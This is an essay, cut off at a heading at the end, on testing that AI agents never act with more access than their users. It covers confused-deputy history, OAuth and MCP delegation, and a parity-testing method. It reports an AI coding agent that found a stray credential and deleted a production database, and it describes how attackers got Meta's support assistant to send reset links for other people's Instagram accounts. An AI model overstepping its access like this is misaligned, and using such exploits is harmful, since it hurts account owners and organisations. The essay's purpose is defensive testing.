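# Testing That an AI Agent Never Has More Access Than the User It Acts For

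## What is being tested, and where the problem comes from

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a file or changing a record, and carries them out for a person through software tools. The tools need an account to access these files and records, and its rights may differ from the person's.

Suppose an employee who isn't allowed to see colleagues' salaries tries to open the salary table in the company's HR database and is denied access. The employee then asks the company's AI agent for the same table. The agent connects through an account that an administrator set up for payroll work, the database runs the query, and the salaries appear in the chat window. The agent used access rights that the employee did not have, even though no one stole a password and the model followed its instructions.

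Testing for this failure means attempting the same action by two paths. The *direct path* is how a user performs the action without the agent, for example through a web page or by calling an API (a programming interface) under their own login. The *agent path* is how the action is performed when the user asks the agent to do it, and it includes the model, its tools, its credentials and any stored copies of data. A *parity check* compares the two paths for the same user, action, object and system state. If the agent path succeeds where the system refuses the user's direct attempt, the tester has found *excess access*.

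A failure of this kind affected Instagram users in the spring of 2026. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, reports that the company discovered a vulnerability in an AI-assisted account recovery system on May 31. If an account had no two-factor authentication, a stranger could name it in a chat with the support assistant and have the assistant send a password reset link to an address the stranger chose. According to this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (2026), the hacks began around April 17, about six weeks before Meta discovered the vulnerability. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* lists 20,225 people affected, though SecurityWeek cautioned that legitimate owners, rather than hackers, may have accessed some of those accounts.

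Meta said the tool had worked as intended, but a bug in separate code meant that the address the requester gave was never compared with the one on file. According to Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, the missing check was whether the person in the chat owned the account. Unlike an API request, a typed sentence doesn't carry its sender's identity, so the software has to attach that identity again before the tool runs. Either check would probably have stopped the attack, and both belong in ordinary code outside the model. A tester with two throwaway accounts could have looked for the flaw in an afternoon by trying to send one account's reset link to the other's address, once through the ordinary recovery page and once through the assistant.

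### Whose permission the system checks

The Instagram case and the salary case go wrong at different steps. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines authentication as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and authorization as granting a principal access to certain information. A principal is any entity to which a system grants rights, such as a user or a service account. Instagram's assistant never authenticated the stranger as the account's owner. In the salary case, authentication works, since the employee has logged in and the agent's software has the employee's name. Authorization fails because the database checks the permissions of the agent's account and never receives the employee's name.

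The opening part of the same work, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, states the rule of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The salary database did check the query at its *enforcement point*, where the software allows or refuses a call before it takes effect. But Saltzer and Schroeder added that the rule requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, and the database treated the agent as the source. They were also wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have ended since then.

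In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) apply complete mediation to agents by requiring an authorization check at each tool call. They consider a broad credential issued at the start of a session insufficient, because an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack authority for a particular action. That authority must come from the right person, for that operation, and within what that person delegated.

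### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

The problem is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gives the standard example, a "nearly true" story with inessential details changed. The events took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's compiler was in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. Hardy's colleagues had also made the compiler collect statistics on which programming language features people used and write them to a file named STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. That directory also held BILL, the file with the billing information. A user learned that name and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The compiler asked the operating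 system to open BILL for writing. The operating system opened the file because the compiler had the license, and the compiler wrote debugging output over the billing information.

Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found a problem with each. The compiler could reject output files in other people's directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could reject anything in SYSX, but that directory name did not exist when the programmers wrote the debugging code, and some users might have a legitimate right to write there. Rejecting only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and the rule would need an amendment for every new one. The debugging code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong only when someone later added the license for the statistics. Agent testers face the same problem, because a new right for one tool can create excess access in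 a function whose code nobody has changed.

Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources. It was supposed to use the authority of the user who had started it to write the debugging output, and its own license to write the statistics. Requests to the operating system had no place to record which authority applied, so the system allowed a request if either one covered it. A program in this position is a *confused deputy*, meaning that it has its own authority and is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. In the salary case, the payroll account corresponds to the license.

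Tymshare then added a system call that let a program "switch hats" by selecting one of its two authorities before making a request. Under the user's authority, the request to open BILL would have failed. But some applications soon needed more than two authorities, and some kinds of authority had nothing to do with files. Hardy came to prefer capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable token that names an object and proves the right to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name, and a user with no right to BILL would have no capability for it to give.

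### Two attempted cures

Unix had its own version of the compiler's license, a "setuid" mark on a program file that makes the program run with the privileges of the file's owner, whoever starts it. The system therefore keeps two identities for the running program. The real user ID belongs to the person who started it, and the effective user ID normally determines what it may open. In 1979, Version 7 of Unix added a call named access(), which checks permissions on a file using the real ID. According to the current manual page, Linux man-pages' *access(2)* (2026), the call checks whether the user who invoked the program could read, write or execute the file. A careful program could call access() first and open the file only if the check passed.

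*Fixing Races for Fun and Profit* (Dean and Hu, 2004) describes how an attacker can exploit the gap between the two calls. The user gives the program the path of a harmless file, and access() approves it. Before the program opens the path, the user changes the file system so that the same path leads to a protected file. The program then opens the protected file with its owner's privileges. Dean and Hu also proved that no sequence of repeated checks removes the problem if the program can check permission only by path, no call both checks and opens, and the attacker can win every race. In their proof, the attacker swaps in the harmless file just before each check and the protected file just after it. Every check then examines the harmless file and every other call reaches the same protected file, so the results are consistent and the program can't detect the swaps.

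The attack's success rate turned out to be a poor guide to the danger of the race, because it reflected how good the attack program was more than how safe the code was. Dean and Hu's carefully tuned attack succeeded 14 times in a million attempts on a 500 MHz machine running FreeBSD, and 1,316 times in a million on a workstation from the early 1990s. On a Linux machine similar to the FreeBSD one, it succeeded once in 500,000 attempts and then not at all in a further million. Dean and Hu proposed repeating the check and the opening *k* more times, so that an attacker would have to win at least 2*k* + 1 races. A year later, *Fixing Races for Fun and Profit*, by Borisov, Johnson and colleagues, described an attack that beat this defence with very high probability, and concluded that privileged programs must never use access().

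The Linux manual page now warns against the pattern and describes a safer alternative, in which the program temporarily switches its effective ID to the real one and then opens the file. The program is then acting as the user, so the operating system checks permission and opens the file in a single operation. An agent that looks up the employee's rights in a permissions service and then runs the query under its own account reintroduces the gap, since permissions can change between the lookup and the query.

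The other attempted solution came from smartphones, where each application has its own permissions and applications can send each other requests. In *Permission Re-Delegation* (2011), Felt, Wang and colleagues studied what happens when an application with a permission performs a privileged task for one without it. They collected 872 Android applications: the 16 core system applications that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free ones and the 100 most popular paid ones. They checked each application's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and public interfaces, and found that 320 applications (37 percent) had sensitive permissions and also exposed an unprotected interface to other applications.

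That figure measures exposure. To find actual vulnerabilities, the researchers examined the system applications, 11 of which were among the 320. They disassembled the code, mapped which functions called which, and searched for routes from a public entry point to a protected system call. They then built a test for each route whose call had a visible side effect, so they could tell whether the attack had worked. They found 15 vulnerabilities in 5 applications. For example, the phone's Settings application switched WiFi, Bluetooth and location tracking on or off when its own buttons sent it an internal message, and it accepted the same message from any other application on the phone. The count is probably low because the search tool could not follow some common programming structures.

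Their remedy, IPC Inspection (IPC stands for inter-process communication), works in the operating system and needs no good behaviour from the deputy's developer. When a requester *R* sends a message to a deputy *D*, the system cuts the deputy's permissions *P* down to those that both hold:

$$P_t(D) = P_{t-1}(D) \cap P_{t-1}(R)$$

IPC Inspection keeps only the overlap of the two authorities, whereas Tymshare's system had added them together. The prototype stopped every attack the team had found, but it would also have interfered with Beer Cloud, an application that located bars by the beers they served and relied on a separate barcode scanner that used the camera. The scanner would lose access to the camera whenever Beer Cloud called it, unless Beer Cloud's developer requested a camera permission that the application did not otherwise need. The mechanism also did not cover information that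 the deputy already had, so an application could still pass on a location it had looked up earlier for its own purposes.

### The property and its four outcomes

The requirement on an agent can be put in one line. Let Direct(*u*, *a*, *o*, *s*) be true if user *u*, working without the agent, succeeds in performing action *a* on object *o* while the system is in state *s*. Let Agent(*u*, *a*, *o*, *s*) be true if the same action takes effect when *u* asks the agent for it. Then the property is

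$$\forall u, a, o, s:\quad \text{Agent}(u,a,o,s) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Direct}(u,a,o,s)$$

The property being tested is that, for every user, action, object and state, if the agent path allows the action, the direct path allows it too. Whether an action "takes effect" depends on what happens in the database or file system, not on what the agent says in the chat. An agent may say it cannot help after it has already run the query, or report a change it never made.

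Testing can refute the property with a single counterexample, but no finite number of passing pairs of attempts can prove it. Saltzer and Schroeder were referring to this difficulty when they called preventing all unauthorized use "a negative kind of requirement". Each pair has one of four outcomes.

| Direct path | Agent path | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Allows | Allows | The paths agree. The policy itself may still be wrong. |
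| Refuses | Refuses | The paths agree, if both refused for lack of permission. |
| Refuses | Allows | Excess access. The property is false. |
| Allows | Refuses | The agent can do less than the user, by design or through a fault. |

Only the third row breaks the property, but the two rows where the paths agree can mislead. If a misconfigured database lets every employee read the salary table, both paths allow the query and the parity check passes, although the company has a serious problem. When both paths refuse, the agent may have failed because a tool timed out or the model misunderstood the request, in which case its refusal is not evidence about permissions. The result also depends on how finely the tester defines the object. If the object is "the HR database", an employee who may read only the staff phone list in it is allowed on both paths, and the tester records agreement even though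 the agent is handing over salaries.

The fourth row concerns usefulness, not excess access. A company may have decided that its agent should never approve payments, even for people who may approve them, or someone may have forgotten to grant the agent a right it needs. IPC Inspection produces this row whenever the deputy lacks a right that the requester has, because it limits the deputy to the rights they both hold. That limit also rules out the third row for any new call the deputy makes on a requester's behalf. But the property also covers stored copies of data, which are part of the agent path. A location looked up earlier, or a salary table that the agent copied into a search index last week, counts as excess access if it reaches someone who could not have fetched it directly.

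Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, give a definition of the confused deputy that comes close to this one. They represent permissions as a graph *R*, in which an edge from one party to another means that the first may access or influence the second. A confused deputy attack occurs when an agent's action accesses a target for an authenticated user and

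$$(s_{user}, s_{target}) \notin R \quad\text{but}\quad (s_{agent}, s_{target}) \in R$$

The paper's example is also a user who asks for everyone's salary, and the two definitions agree on that case. They differ when a user has some access but not enough. An employee who may read their own pay record has an edge to it in the graph. If the agent then changes the record at the employee's request, there is no confused deputy under the graph definition, because edges aren't labeled with the kind of action, but a parity check on the action "change" would show excess access. Treating reading and changing as separate targets could fix this. The graph also describes what the permissions are supposed to be, so a tester who relies on it needs an accurate copy, whereas the parity property concerns what happens when someone attempts an action.

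The framework's classification is also a little odd. Siu and colleagues file the confused deputy under violations of source authorization, the requirement that commands come from authenticated sources. But any logged-in employee meets that requirement as the paper formally defines it. Data isolation seems to be the part of their formal test that catches the salary case. It forbids information from flowing between parties with no permitted edge between them.

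### Least privilege and the user's intent

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege requires every program and user to operate with the smallest set of privileges the job needs. For an agent, this normally means holding fewer privileges than its user, whereas parity only requires that it hold no more. Suppose a finance director who may read every salary and approve any payment asks an agent to summarise one invoice. An agent running with all of the director's rights passes every parity check but has far more access than the summary needs, so a mistake in its next step could do as much damage as the director could. A small set of rights does not guarantee parity either. An agent whose only privilege is to read the salary table still has excess access when it serves an employee who may not read it. The two aims can also conflict, as they did for Beer Cloud, whose developer would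 have had to request more permissions to keep the deputy from exceeding its caller's.

A parity check doesn't include information about what the user wanted, so it can't test whether the agent followed the user's intent. Siu and colleagues describe a cooking assistant whose user asks it to find a recipe and order the ingredients. The recipe recommends a particular pan, and the assistant also adds a new skillet to the shopping cart. Parity holds because the user could have bought the skillet without the assistant, even though nobody asked for it. Parity also holds when hidden instructions in a document (prompt injection) lead an agent to delete files that its user had the right to delete. Siu and colleagues cover such cases with separate conditions, task alignment and action alignment, which compare what the agent did with what the user wanted. A more obedient model can't be expected to remove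 excess access either, since the salary agent did exactly what the employee asked.

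## Working out whose authority each tool call carries

Before predicting where excess access might occur, a tester needs to know which credential each tool presents to the system it calls. The chat window looks the same whether a query runs under the employee's login or an administrator's, so the tester starts with an inventory, with one entry for each route from the agent to a system. One tool can have several routes, for example if it uses the employee's token while the employee is online and a service account for a nightly job. Each entry lists the system, the credential, the account it identifies, what that account may do, and who can use the tool. Configuration files show which credential the developer intended, but the called system's log shows which account made the call, so the tester should go by the log if the two disagree.

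The tester can use the inventory to work out the *effective permission* of each route, which is what a call can do once the rights of the user, the agent and the credential combine. Let *U* be the set of actions on objects that the user can perform directly, and *E* the set that the route allows. Excess access can occur for any action in $E \setminus U$, the set of actions that the route allows but the user can't perform directly. In the table below, *A* stands for the rights of the application that runs the agent, *S* for those of a shared service account and *B* for those of the person who built the agent. For a tool on the user's own computer, *L* is what the user's login allows there and *K* is what any stored keys allow.

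| Arrangement | Effective permission | Where a live call can give excess access |
|---|---|---|
| A token obtained on behalf of the user | $U \cap A$ | Nowhere, if the called system checks the user's rights. If it checks only the application's, anywhere in $A \setminus U$. |
| An exchanged token whose limits come from the application | $A$ | $A \setminus U$, even if the token names the user |
| A shared service account | $S$ | $S \setminus U$, which differs from user to user |
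| The credentials of whoever built the agent | $B$ | $B \setminus U$, which is empty when the builder does the testing |
| A local tool running under the user's login | $L \cup K$ | $K \setminus U$ |

The last column gives a suggested first action to try. For a shared service account, this is an action the account is allowed to take and the test user is not. An agent with several routes has the union of their effective permissions, as Tymshare's compiler did. If a search tool uses the user's token but a reporting tool reaches the same records through a service account, limiting the search tool to the user's permissions doesn't protect those records.

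### Shared accounts, builders' logins and local tools

A shared service account is often the quickest to set up. Many web services use OAuth, a standard that lets an application call a service with a token instead of the user's password. In OAuth's client credentials flow, the application requests a token as itself. Auth0's *On-Behalf-Of Token Exchange* explains that this flow loses the context of any user who started the request, so the called service can identify only the application. The payroll account in the salary case has the same weakness.

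The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common interface through which agents find and call external tools, and an MCP server is a program that offers such tools. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied MCP servers that give agents access to databases in *MAP*. Such a server typically logs in to the database with one account and uses that account for every query. From 10,862 server records in two public collections, the researchers identified 272 repositories for SQL databases and retrieved 254. The other 18 were private or unavailable.

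Hardcoded database credentials appeared in 46 of the 254 repositories (18.1 percent), including 252 passwords and 83 complete connection strings. In 207 repositories (81.5 percent), the setup material requested a higher class of privilege than the operations in the code needed. Forty-seven explicitly requested root, superuser or all privileges, and 31 of those contained only commands for reading and inserting data.

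These figures describe what the projects' files request, and a careful administrator may have supplied a narrower account. The survey also compared privileges with code, not with any user's rights, so it doesn't count cases of excess access. It does suggest that *S* is often much larger than it needs to be. The remedy that Ma and colleagues built also doesn't take the user's rights into account. It gives each server process a ceiling, such as read-only, and blocks any database command above it. In their demonstration, the ceiling stopped a reporting server from deleting a table of users' names and email addresses. But it wouldn't stop a read-only server from showing the salary table to the wrong employee.

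Some databases can prevent a shared account from giving excess access by limiting which rows a query returns according to the end user, as long as the tool passes on the user's identity. The effective permission then shrinks to $S \cap U$. The tester should trace where that identity comes from. If the tool's code takes it from the login session, the user can't easily change it. If the model fills it in as an argument of the tool call, a user may be able to get someone else's rows by claiming to be that person.

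The builder's credentials are harder to spot, because they can look like an ordinary user's. Suppose an HR analyst builds an agent, connects it to the salary table with her own login and shares it with her department. Everyone who uses it reads salaries as the analyst. When she tests the agent, the direct path and the agent path give the same result for every action, since *U* and *B* are the same set, so the test needs a second person with fewer rights. The agent's access also changes whenever the analyst's does, so a promotion could give the whole department new access. The database log will record every query under her name.

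A local tool can exceed its user's access through the credentials it picks up, even though the operating system applies the user's own file permissions to a program that the user starts. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) document *Authorization* (2026) says that servers that communicate through standard input and output, as local ones usually do, should take their credentials from the environment. *MCPs Identity Crisis* (peteski22, 2025) gives three examples from official MCP servers: GitHub's takes a personal access token, Grafana's a service account token, and Stripe's a secret key. A personal token normally grants no more than its owner's rights, so it causes no trouble if the owner is also the user. A service account token may allow much more than the user is permitted to do.

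The inventory should also include credentials that nobody meant the agent to use. Okta's *An AI agent is not a service app* (2026) describes how a coding agent at PocketOS found a long-lived credential with far more authority than its task required and used it to delete a production database in seconds. A tester who listed only the configured tools would have missed that credential.

### Tokens obtained on behalf of the user

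The called system must make two checks to enforce an effective permission of $U \cap A$. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* explains them with a user, Alice, who opens a file in OneDrive through a client application. OneDrive checks that Alice or her administrator has granted the application the required *scope*, a named permission such as Files.Read. It also checks that Alice herself may read the file. She gets the file only if both checks pass.

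| | Application has Files.Read for Alice | Application lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| The file is in Alice's OneDrive | Allowed | Refused |
| The file is in another user's OneDrive | Refused | Refused |

The lower-left cell is the most useful for a parity check, because the application has its scope and only Alice's lack of rights stops the request. In both cells on the right, the application lacks its scope and the request returns a 403, so a refusal there doesn't show that OneDrive checked Alice's rights. A tester who uses an application without the necessary scope may be reassured by many refusals that have nothing to do with the user.

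Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* uses the term "effective permission" for the same overlap that IPC Inspection computed on phones. Giving an application permission to update every user's profile doesn't let each of its users edit everyone else's. But the scope in the token doesn't enforce this limit, so the called system has to check the user's rights in its own records. A company that writes its own salary service has to write that check too. If its developers check only the scope, the effective permission becomes *A*.

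Entra, Microsoft's identity service, has an *on-behalf-of flow*, a sequence in which a service obtains a token to call another service for a named user. In the steps that Microsoft describes, the agent's back end would be the service in the middle:

1. The user signs in to a client application, which calls the back end with a token. The token's *audience*, the service it is meant for, is the back end.
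2. The back end sends that token to Entra with its own client ID, a secret or certificate, and the scopes it wants at the salary service. A further field marks the request as on-behalf-of.
3. Entra validates the back end's credentials and the user's token, and issues a new token for the salary service.
4. The back end calls the salary service with the new token.

Entra uses only delegated scopes in this flow, never application roles, so the back end can't add its own rights to the user's. The flow works only for users, so an agent that runs with nobody signed in must request an app-only token as itself. With that token, it can reach any data its application permissions cover. An app-only call is a separate entry in the inventory, even if the same tool also makes calls on behalf of users.

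Entra can also fail to issue the token because the salary service requires another sign-in step, such as multifactor authentication. The agent's request then fails even though the user may well have permission, and a tester who reads only "access failed" would misclassify the result.

Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes another layer for agents, in which each agent identity is the child of a "blueprint". The blueprint obtains a token for the child, and the child presents it to Entra along with the user's token. Entra checks that the blueprint's token belongs to that child and that the user's token has the blueprint as its audience. Children can inherit delegated permissions that an administrator has approved for the blueprint, so one approval can enlarge *A* for many agents at once. Each agent is still limited to the overlap with *U*, but only at services that check the user.

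### Exchanging one token for another

Microsoft's flow uses an older kind of request, but several identity companies use a more general standard, RFC 8693. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a client trades one token for another at an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. The request includes fields for its type and the format of each token it contains. The fields below matter most for working out whose authority the new token carries.

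| Field | What it contains | In the salary example |
|---|---|---|
| subject_token (required) | Proof of the person the client is acting for | The employee's login token |
| actor_token (optional) | Proof of the party that will do the acting | The agent's own token |
| audience or resource (optional) | The service where the client wants to use the new token | The salary service |
| scope (optional) | The rights the client wants there | Read own pay |
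| "sub" in the new token | The person | The employee |
| "act" in the new token | The party now acting for that person | The agent |

If the client names several services and several scopes, the request covers every combination. A request for "read" and "write" at the payroll service and the staff directory therefore includes write access to both. The server may grant less than the client requested, but must then state the scope it granted. The tester should therefore record the scope of the issued token, not the scope in the agent's configuration.

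A subject token can also carry a "may_act" claim, which names a party that may act for the token's owner. In the standard's worked example, an ordinary user's token names an administrator in this claim. The administrator's token goes into the actor field, and the server issues a new token with the user as "sub", the administrator as "act", and the same scopes as the user's original token. If the called service looked up the administrator's rights instead of the user's, it would grant excess access even though the token contained no error.

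When the agent passes a request through several services, the "act" claim can list the current actor with earlier actors nested inside. The receiving service must ignore the nested actors when it decides on access. A tester can use their names to reconstruct the request's route, but they aren't evidence that any service along it checked the user's rights.

RFC 8693 distinguishes *delegation* from *impersonation*. With impersonation, the agent gets a token that identifies the employee, and within the token's limits the salary service can't distinguish the agent from the employee. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token identifies both the agent and the employee. A token request with no actor token can only produce impersonation.

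Delegation makes it easier than impersonation to find out afterwards who did what, but it isn't automatically better at keeping the agent within the user's access. Jones and colleagues describe one form in which a service uses its own credentials and adds a note that it is acting for the user. If the called system bases authorization on the credentials and only logs the note, the agent acts with its own permissions, which may exceed the user's. An impersonation token stands for the user, so it should carry only the user's rights. That depends on the authorization server granting only what the user has, and RFC 8693 leaves the contents of tokens and the rules for issuing them to each deployment.

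### The identity assertion grant and Okta's test

*Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) proposes a way for one application to call another company's application on a user's behalf. The grant is called ID-JAG for short, and the wider pattern is called Cross-App Access. The method relies on the identity provider, the service through which an employer's staff sign in to both applications.

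The agent's application first sends the identity provider proof of the user's sign-in and receives a signed ID-JAG through an RFC 8693 exchange. The ID-JAG identifies the user, the application and the authorization server that should receive it, and it can list scopes. The application presents it to that server, which belongs to the other company. The server matches the user to a local account, applies its own policy and decides what access token to issue, if any. The user doesn't have to approve the connection on a separate screen.

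Okta, an identity company, compared this arrangement with a simpler one in June 2026. Its test agent worked with a finance MCP server with three scopes, for reading one's own salary, reading all salaries and changing salaries. Charlie, an engineer, was entitled only to the first. Alice, who planned compensation, could read all salaries, and Bob, the chief financial officer, could also change them. Each user made three requests, each with one more scope than the last.

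In one model, Okta registered the agent as a "service app", an ordinary application identity, and used an RFC 8693 token exchange. In the other, the agent had its own identity and used ID-JAG.

| User | Read own salary | Also read all salaries | Also change salaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charlie | Both models granted | Service app granted, agent identity refused | Service app granted, agent identity refused |
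| Alice | Both models granted | Both models granted | Service app granted, agent identity refused |
| Bob | Both models granted | Both models granted | Both models granted |

Three of the nine requests went beyond the user's rights. The service-app model granted all three, and the agent-identity model refused them. Many informal tests leave out legitimate requests, but the six here are just as important to the design because they show that the agent-identity model's refusals weren't caused by a broken connection.

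According to Okta, the service-app path bypassed Charlie's identity, yet the token that lets his agent read every salary has Charlie's address in its "sub" field and no "act" claim. A tester who checked only that the token named the right user would have passed it. The server had put the application's rights into a token that named the user, which is the second arrangement in the table of effective permissions.

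The ID-JAG from Charlie's refused request also contained the scope for reading all salaries. The finance server's authorization server then evaluated its policy and returned "access_denied". So an excessive scope in an ID-JAG is a request that another server may still reject, and a tester who stopped at that token would have reported a false alarm.

Okta sells the agent-identity model and helped write ID-JAG, so it had an interest in this result. The published evidence consists of issued tokens and error messages, and doesn't show salaries being returned or changed. A finance server that checked Charlie's group before reading the table could still have refused him, despite the token. The result also doesn't show a defect in RFC 8693, since both models used a token exchange. The authorization server's policy took account of Charlie's entitlements in one model, but in the other it granted whatever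 the application was allowed to request. A different server could apply the stricter policy to service apps too. The test does establish that the looser configuration exists in a mainstream product and that its tokens look normal.

### Where the standards for agents stand

RFC 8693 is a Proposed Standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), but the newer documents about agents are drafts, which lapse after six months unless a new revision replaces them. Revision 04 of ID-JAG, a draft of the IETF's OAuth working group, appeared on 21 May 2026 and expires on 22 November. ID-JAG builds on a broader draft about carrying identity between organisations, on which the IETF (2026) invited final comments until 11 May.

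RFC 8693 defines the "act" claim, but existing standards don't use it consistently across token types or specify whether an actor is a person, a service or an AI agent. Any tester who decodes tokens will notice this gap, which *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses. It was an individual proposal from April 2026, with an expiry date of 1 November.

Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025) made another individual proposal, *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, in which the user approves a specific agent by name and the agent proves its identity when it collects the token. They last revised the draft in August 2025, and it expired in February 2026. Products may still implement it, or an old revision of another draft, so a tester can learn very little about what the tokens contain from the phrase "supports on-behalf-of for agents" on a data sheet.

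### What MCP requires, and what it leaves open

Authorization remains optional in the July 2026 version of MCP, but a client that uses it must name the intended server when it requests a token, and the server must verify that the token was meant for it. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) describes this version as hardening the protocol after failures involving token audiences and confused deputies.

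The rules also ban "token passthrough", in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it there. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* explains that passthrough could let the client get around controls such as rate limits, make logs show the wrong source for a request, and let someone with a stolen token use the server as a proxy for extracting data. The protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires a server that calls another service to use a separate token issued by that service's authorization server.

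The specification doesn't define whose rights the separate token must carry. A server can obtain one for the employee through an on-behalf-of flow or use one service account for everybody, and both follow the rule. Passthrough had serious faults, but it carried the user's identity to the service with the data. Criticizing the June 2025 version, peteski22 argued that banning passthrough without a standard replacement predictably led to configured credentials like those for Grafana and Stripe. The July 2026 version keeps the ban and still doesn't define whose rights the token must carry. A server can therefore comply with MCP's token rules and still give every user excess access. The tester has to examine both the call from the agent to the MCP server and the call from that server to the service behind it.

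If a server doesn't say which scopes an operation needs, the client falls back on requesting all the scopes the server lists. A client that needs another scope later in a session should request it together with the ones it already had, so the agent's token may become broader during the session. The Model Context Protocol lists relying on a token's scopes without further authorization on the server as a common mistake. Okta's test didn't reach that server-side authorization check.

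The protocol's documentation also uses "confused deputy" in a narrower sense than Hardy did, for an attack on MCP servers that connect many clients to an outside service under one fixed client ID. The outside service stores a user's approval of that ID, and an attacker exploits the stored approval to obtain access as the user. The MCP server can prevent this by asking for consent separately for each client. A supplier who says it has fixed "the confused deputy problem" in its MCP server may have fixed only this attack, and the server may still use a shared account that can read every salary.

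### When the system has the wrong user

All of these calculations assume that the system has correctly identified the user. In January 2026, ServiceNow, whose software runs internal help desks and other company workflows, disclosed a flaw in its AI platform, CVE-2025-12420, that let someone who had not logged in impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. Broadly, the platform accepted a claimed identity without adequate proof.

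A parity check would have missed this. Suppose the attacker impersonates an administrator. The agent path allows the administrator's actions, and so does the direct path when the tester tries them as the administrator. The results match for every action, and the effective permission may be exactly the intersection of the application's rights and the administrator's. But the person giving the instructions has no rights at all, much like the stranger in the Instagram case.

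The tester should check the identity before comparing any permissions. They can sign in to one of two test accounts, ask the agent to do something harmless that leaves a record, and confirm that the called system attributes the action to that account or to an agent acting for it. They can then enter the other account's name, email address or user ID wherever a user can enter text, and check that the attribution stays the same. MCP servers also issue identifiers for continuing work, such as a shopping cart number, and the Model Context Protocol forbids servers from treating possession of one as proof of identity. The tester should try the first account's identifier while signed in to the second and confirm that the server refuses it. With ID-JAG, the risky step is matching the user to a local account, especially if the server matches by email address and a new employee has inherited a former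 colleague's address.

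## Choosing the direct action to compare with

A parity check compares each tool call with a direct action by the user, but the two rarely match one to one. A single tool call may do the work of one button on a web page, five buttons pressed in a row, or a query that no page offers. The tester has to decide which direct action is equivalent, where to try it, and which differences matter. People who decide differently can reach opposite verdicts on the same agent, as happened with a SharePoint agent in 2025.

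### Matching a tool call to something the user can do

A tool's name is a poor guide to the equivalent direct action, so the tester should first identify what the call reads, what it changes and whom it notifies. The equivalent is a direct action that has the same effects on the same object.

An HR agent might have a tool that moves an employee to another office. The tool changes the location in the employee's record and also updates the payroll calendar, which employees have no right to edit. If the company's self-service page does both when an employee submits a form, the tester should compare the whole tool call with the whole form submission. The page updates the calendar with its own authority, as the company intended. Comparing the call with a direct edit to the calendar from the employee's account would produce a false alarm.

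The inputs also have to match. The page probably takes the staff number from the login session, but the tool may accept any staff number as an argument. If so, the page is the right comparison only when the tool is given the employee's own number.

If no single direct action matches, the tester can break the call into steps $a_1, \dots, a_n$ on objects $o_1, \dots, o_n$ and try them in order as the user. The user could have done the whole job only if

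$$\text{Direct}(u, a_i, o_i, s_{i-1}) \text{ is true for every } i$$

Here $s_0$ is the state before the call, and $s_i$ is the state after the user has completed step *i* without the agent. The order matters because an early step can make a later one legitimate. Krebs on Security (2026) describes a video in which an attacker told Meta's assistant to link a new email address to someone else's Instagram account. The assistant then sent that address a one-time code for resetting the password. Sending a code to a linked address is normal, so a tester who checked only that step, after the assistant had linked the address, would have found the same result on both paths. On the direct path, the attacker should fail at the linking step and so never reach the state where sending the code is legitimate.

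Meta described a reset link with no linking step, so a careful tester would try the reset with and without that step. Some calls have no direct equivalent even after the tester splits them up, and these need other kinds of checks.

### The interface, the API and the policy engine

The tester can get the direct result from the user interface, from the API using the user's login, or from a policy engine, which is a program that evaluates written access rules and returns "allow" or "deny".

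| Baseline | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| User interface | Finding out what an ordinary user can do in practice | Actions that the API accepts although no button offers them |
| API under the user's login | Finding out what the system enforces close to the data | Limits that exist only in the web page, such as an approval screen |
| Policy engine's answer | Checking thousands of combinations without touching any data | Checks in application code, and rules that the live system fails to enforce |

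A missing button doesn't prove that users can no longer perform the action behind it. When Meta announced that it had fixed its support assistant, users of a Telegram channel claimed that the company had only removed the "Get Support" button and that scripts could still use the API behind it, according to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*. Nobody has confirmed the claim, and Meta told Nebraska's attorney general that it had disabled the tool and removed the vulnerable code. But a tester who looked only at the app's screens couldn't have told whether Meta had removed the code or just the button.

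The policy engine has the opposite weakness. Given a rule that reset links go only to an address on file, it would have returned "deny" for the stranger's request while the live system sent the link. The comparison can also miss a mistake in the rules if the agent's software consults the same engine, because both sides then produce the same wrong answer.

The best default is a direct API call under the user's login because, if the client has the right scopes, a refusal usually comes from an enforcement point near the data.

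The baselines disagree often enough that the tester should plan for it. If the interface refuses an action but the API allows it, the user can perform the action without the agent, so strictly there is no excess access. One could still argue for using the interface as the baseline, because few employees can write an API call, and an agent built on the API lets anyone who can type a sentence use a gap that only a few programmers might have found. The right baseline seems to depend on why the interface refuses. If nobody has built a page for the action, the tester should use the API result. If the interface is enforcing a deliberate rule, such as a ban on downloads, the tester should use the rule as the baseline and report the gap in the API as a separate fault.

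When the API allows an action that the policy engine denies, either the live system isn't enforcing the rule or the engine is using old data. The tester should treat refusal as the expected result until the data's owner determines which, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed leak. When the API refuses an action that the engine allows, the tester should check the error. If a token has expired, the tester should repeat the test, but a refusal from a permission check in application code is real, even though the engine doesn't cover that check.

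### What counts as a difference

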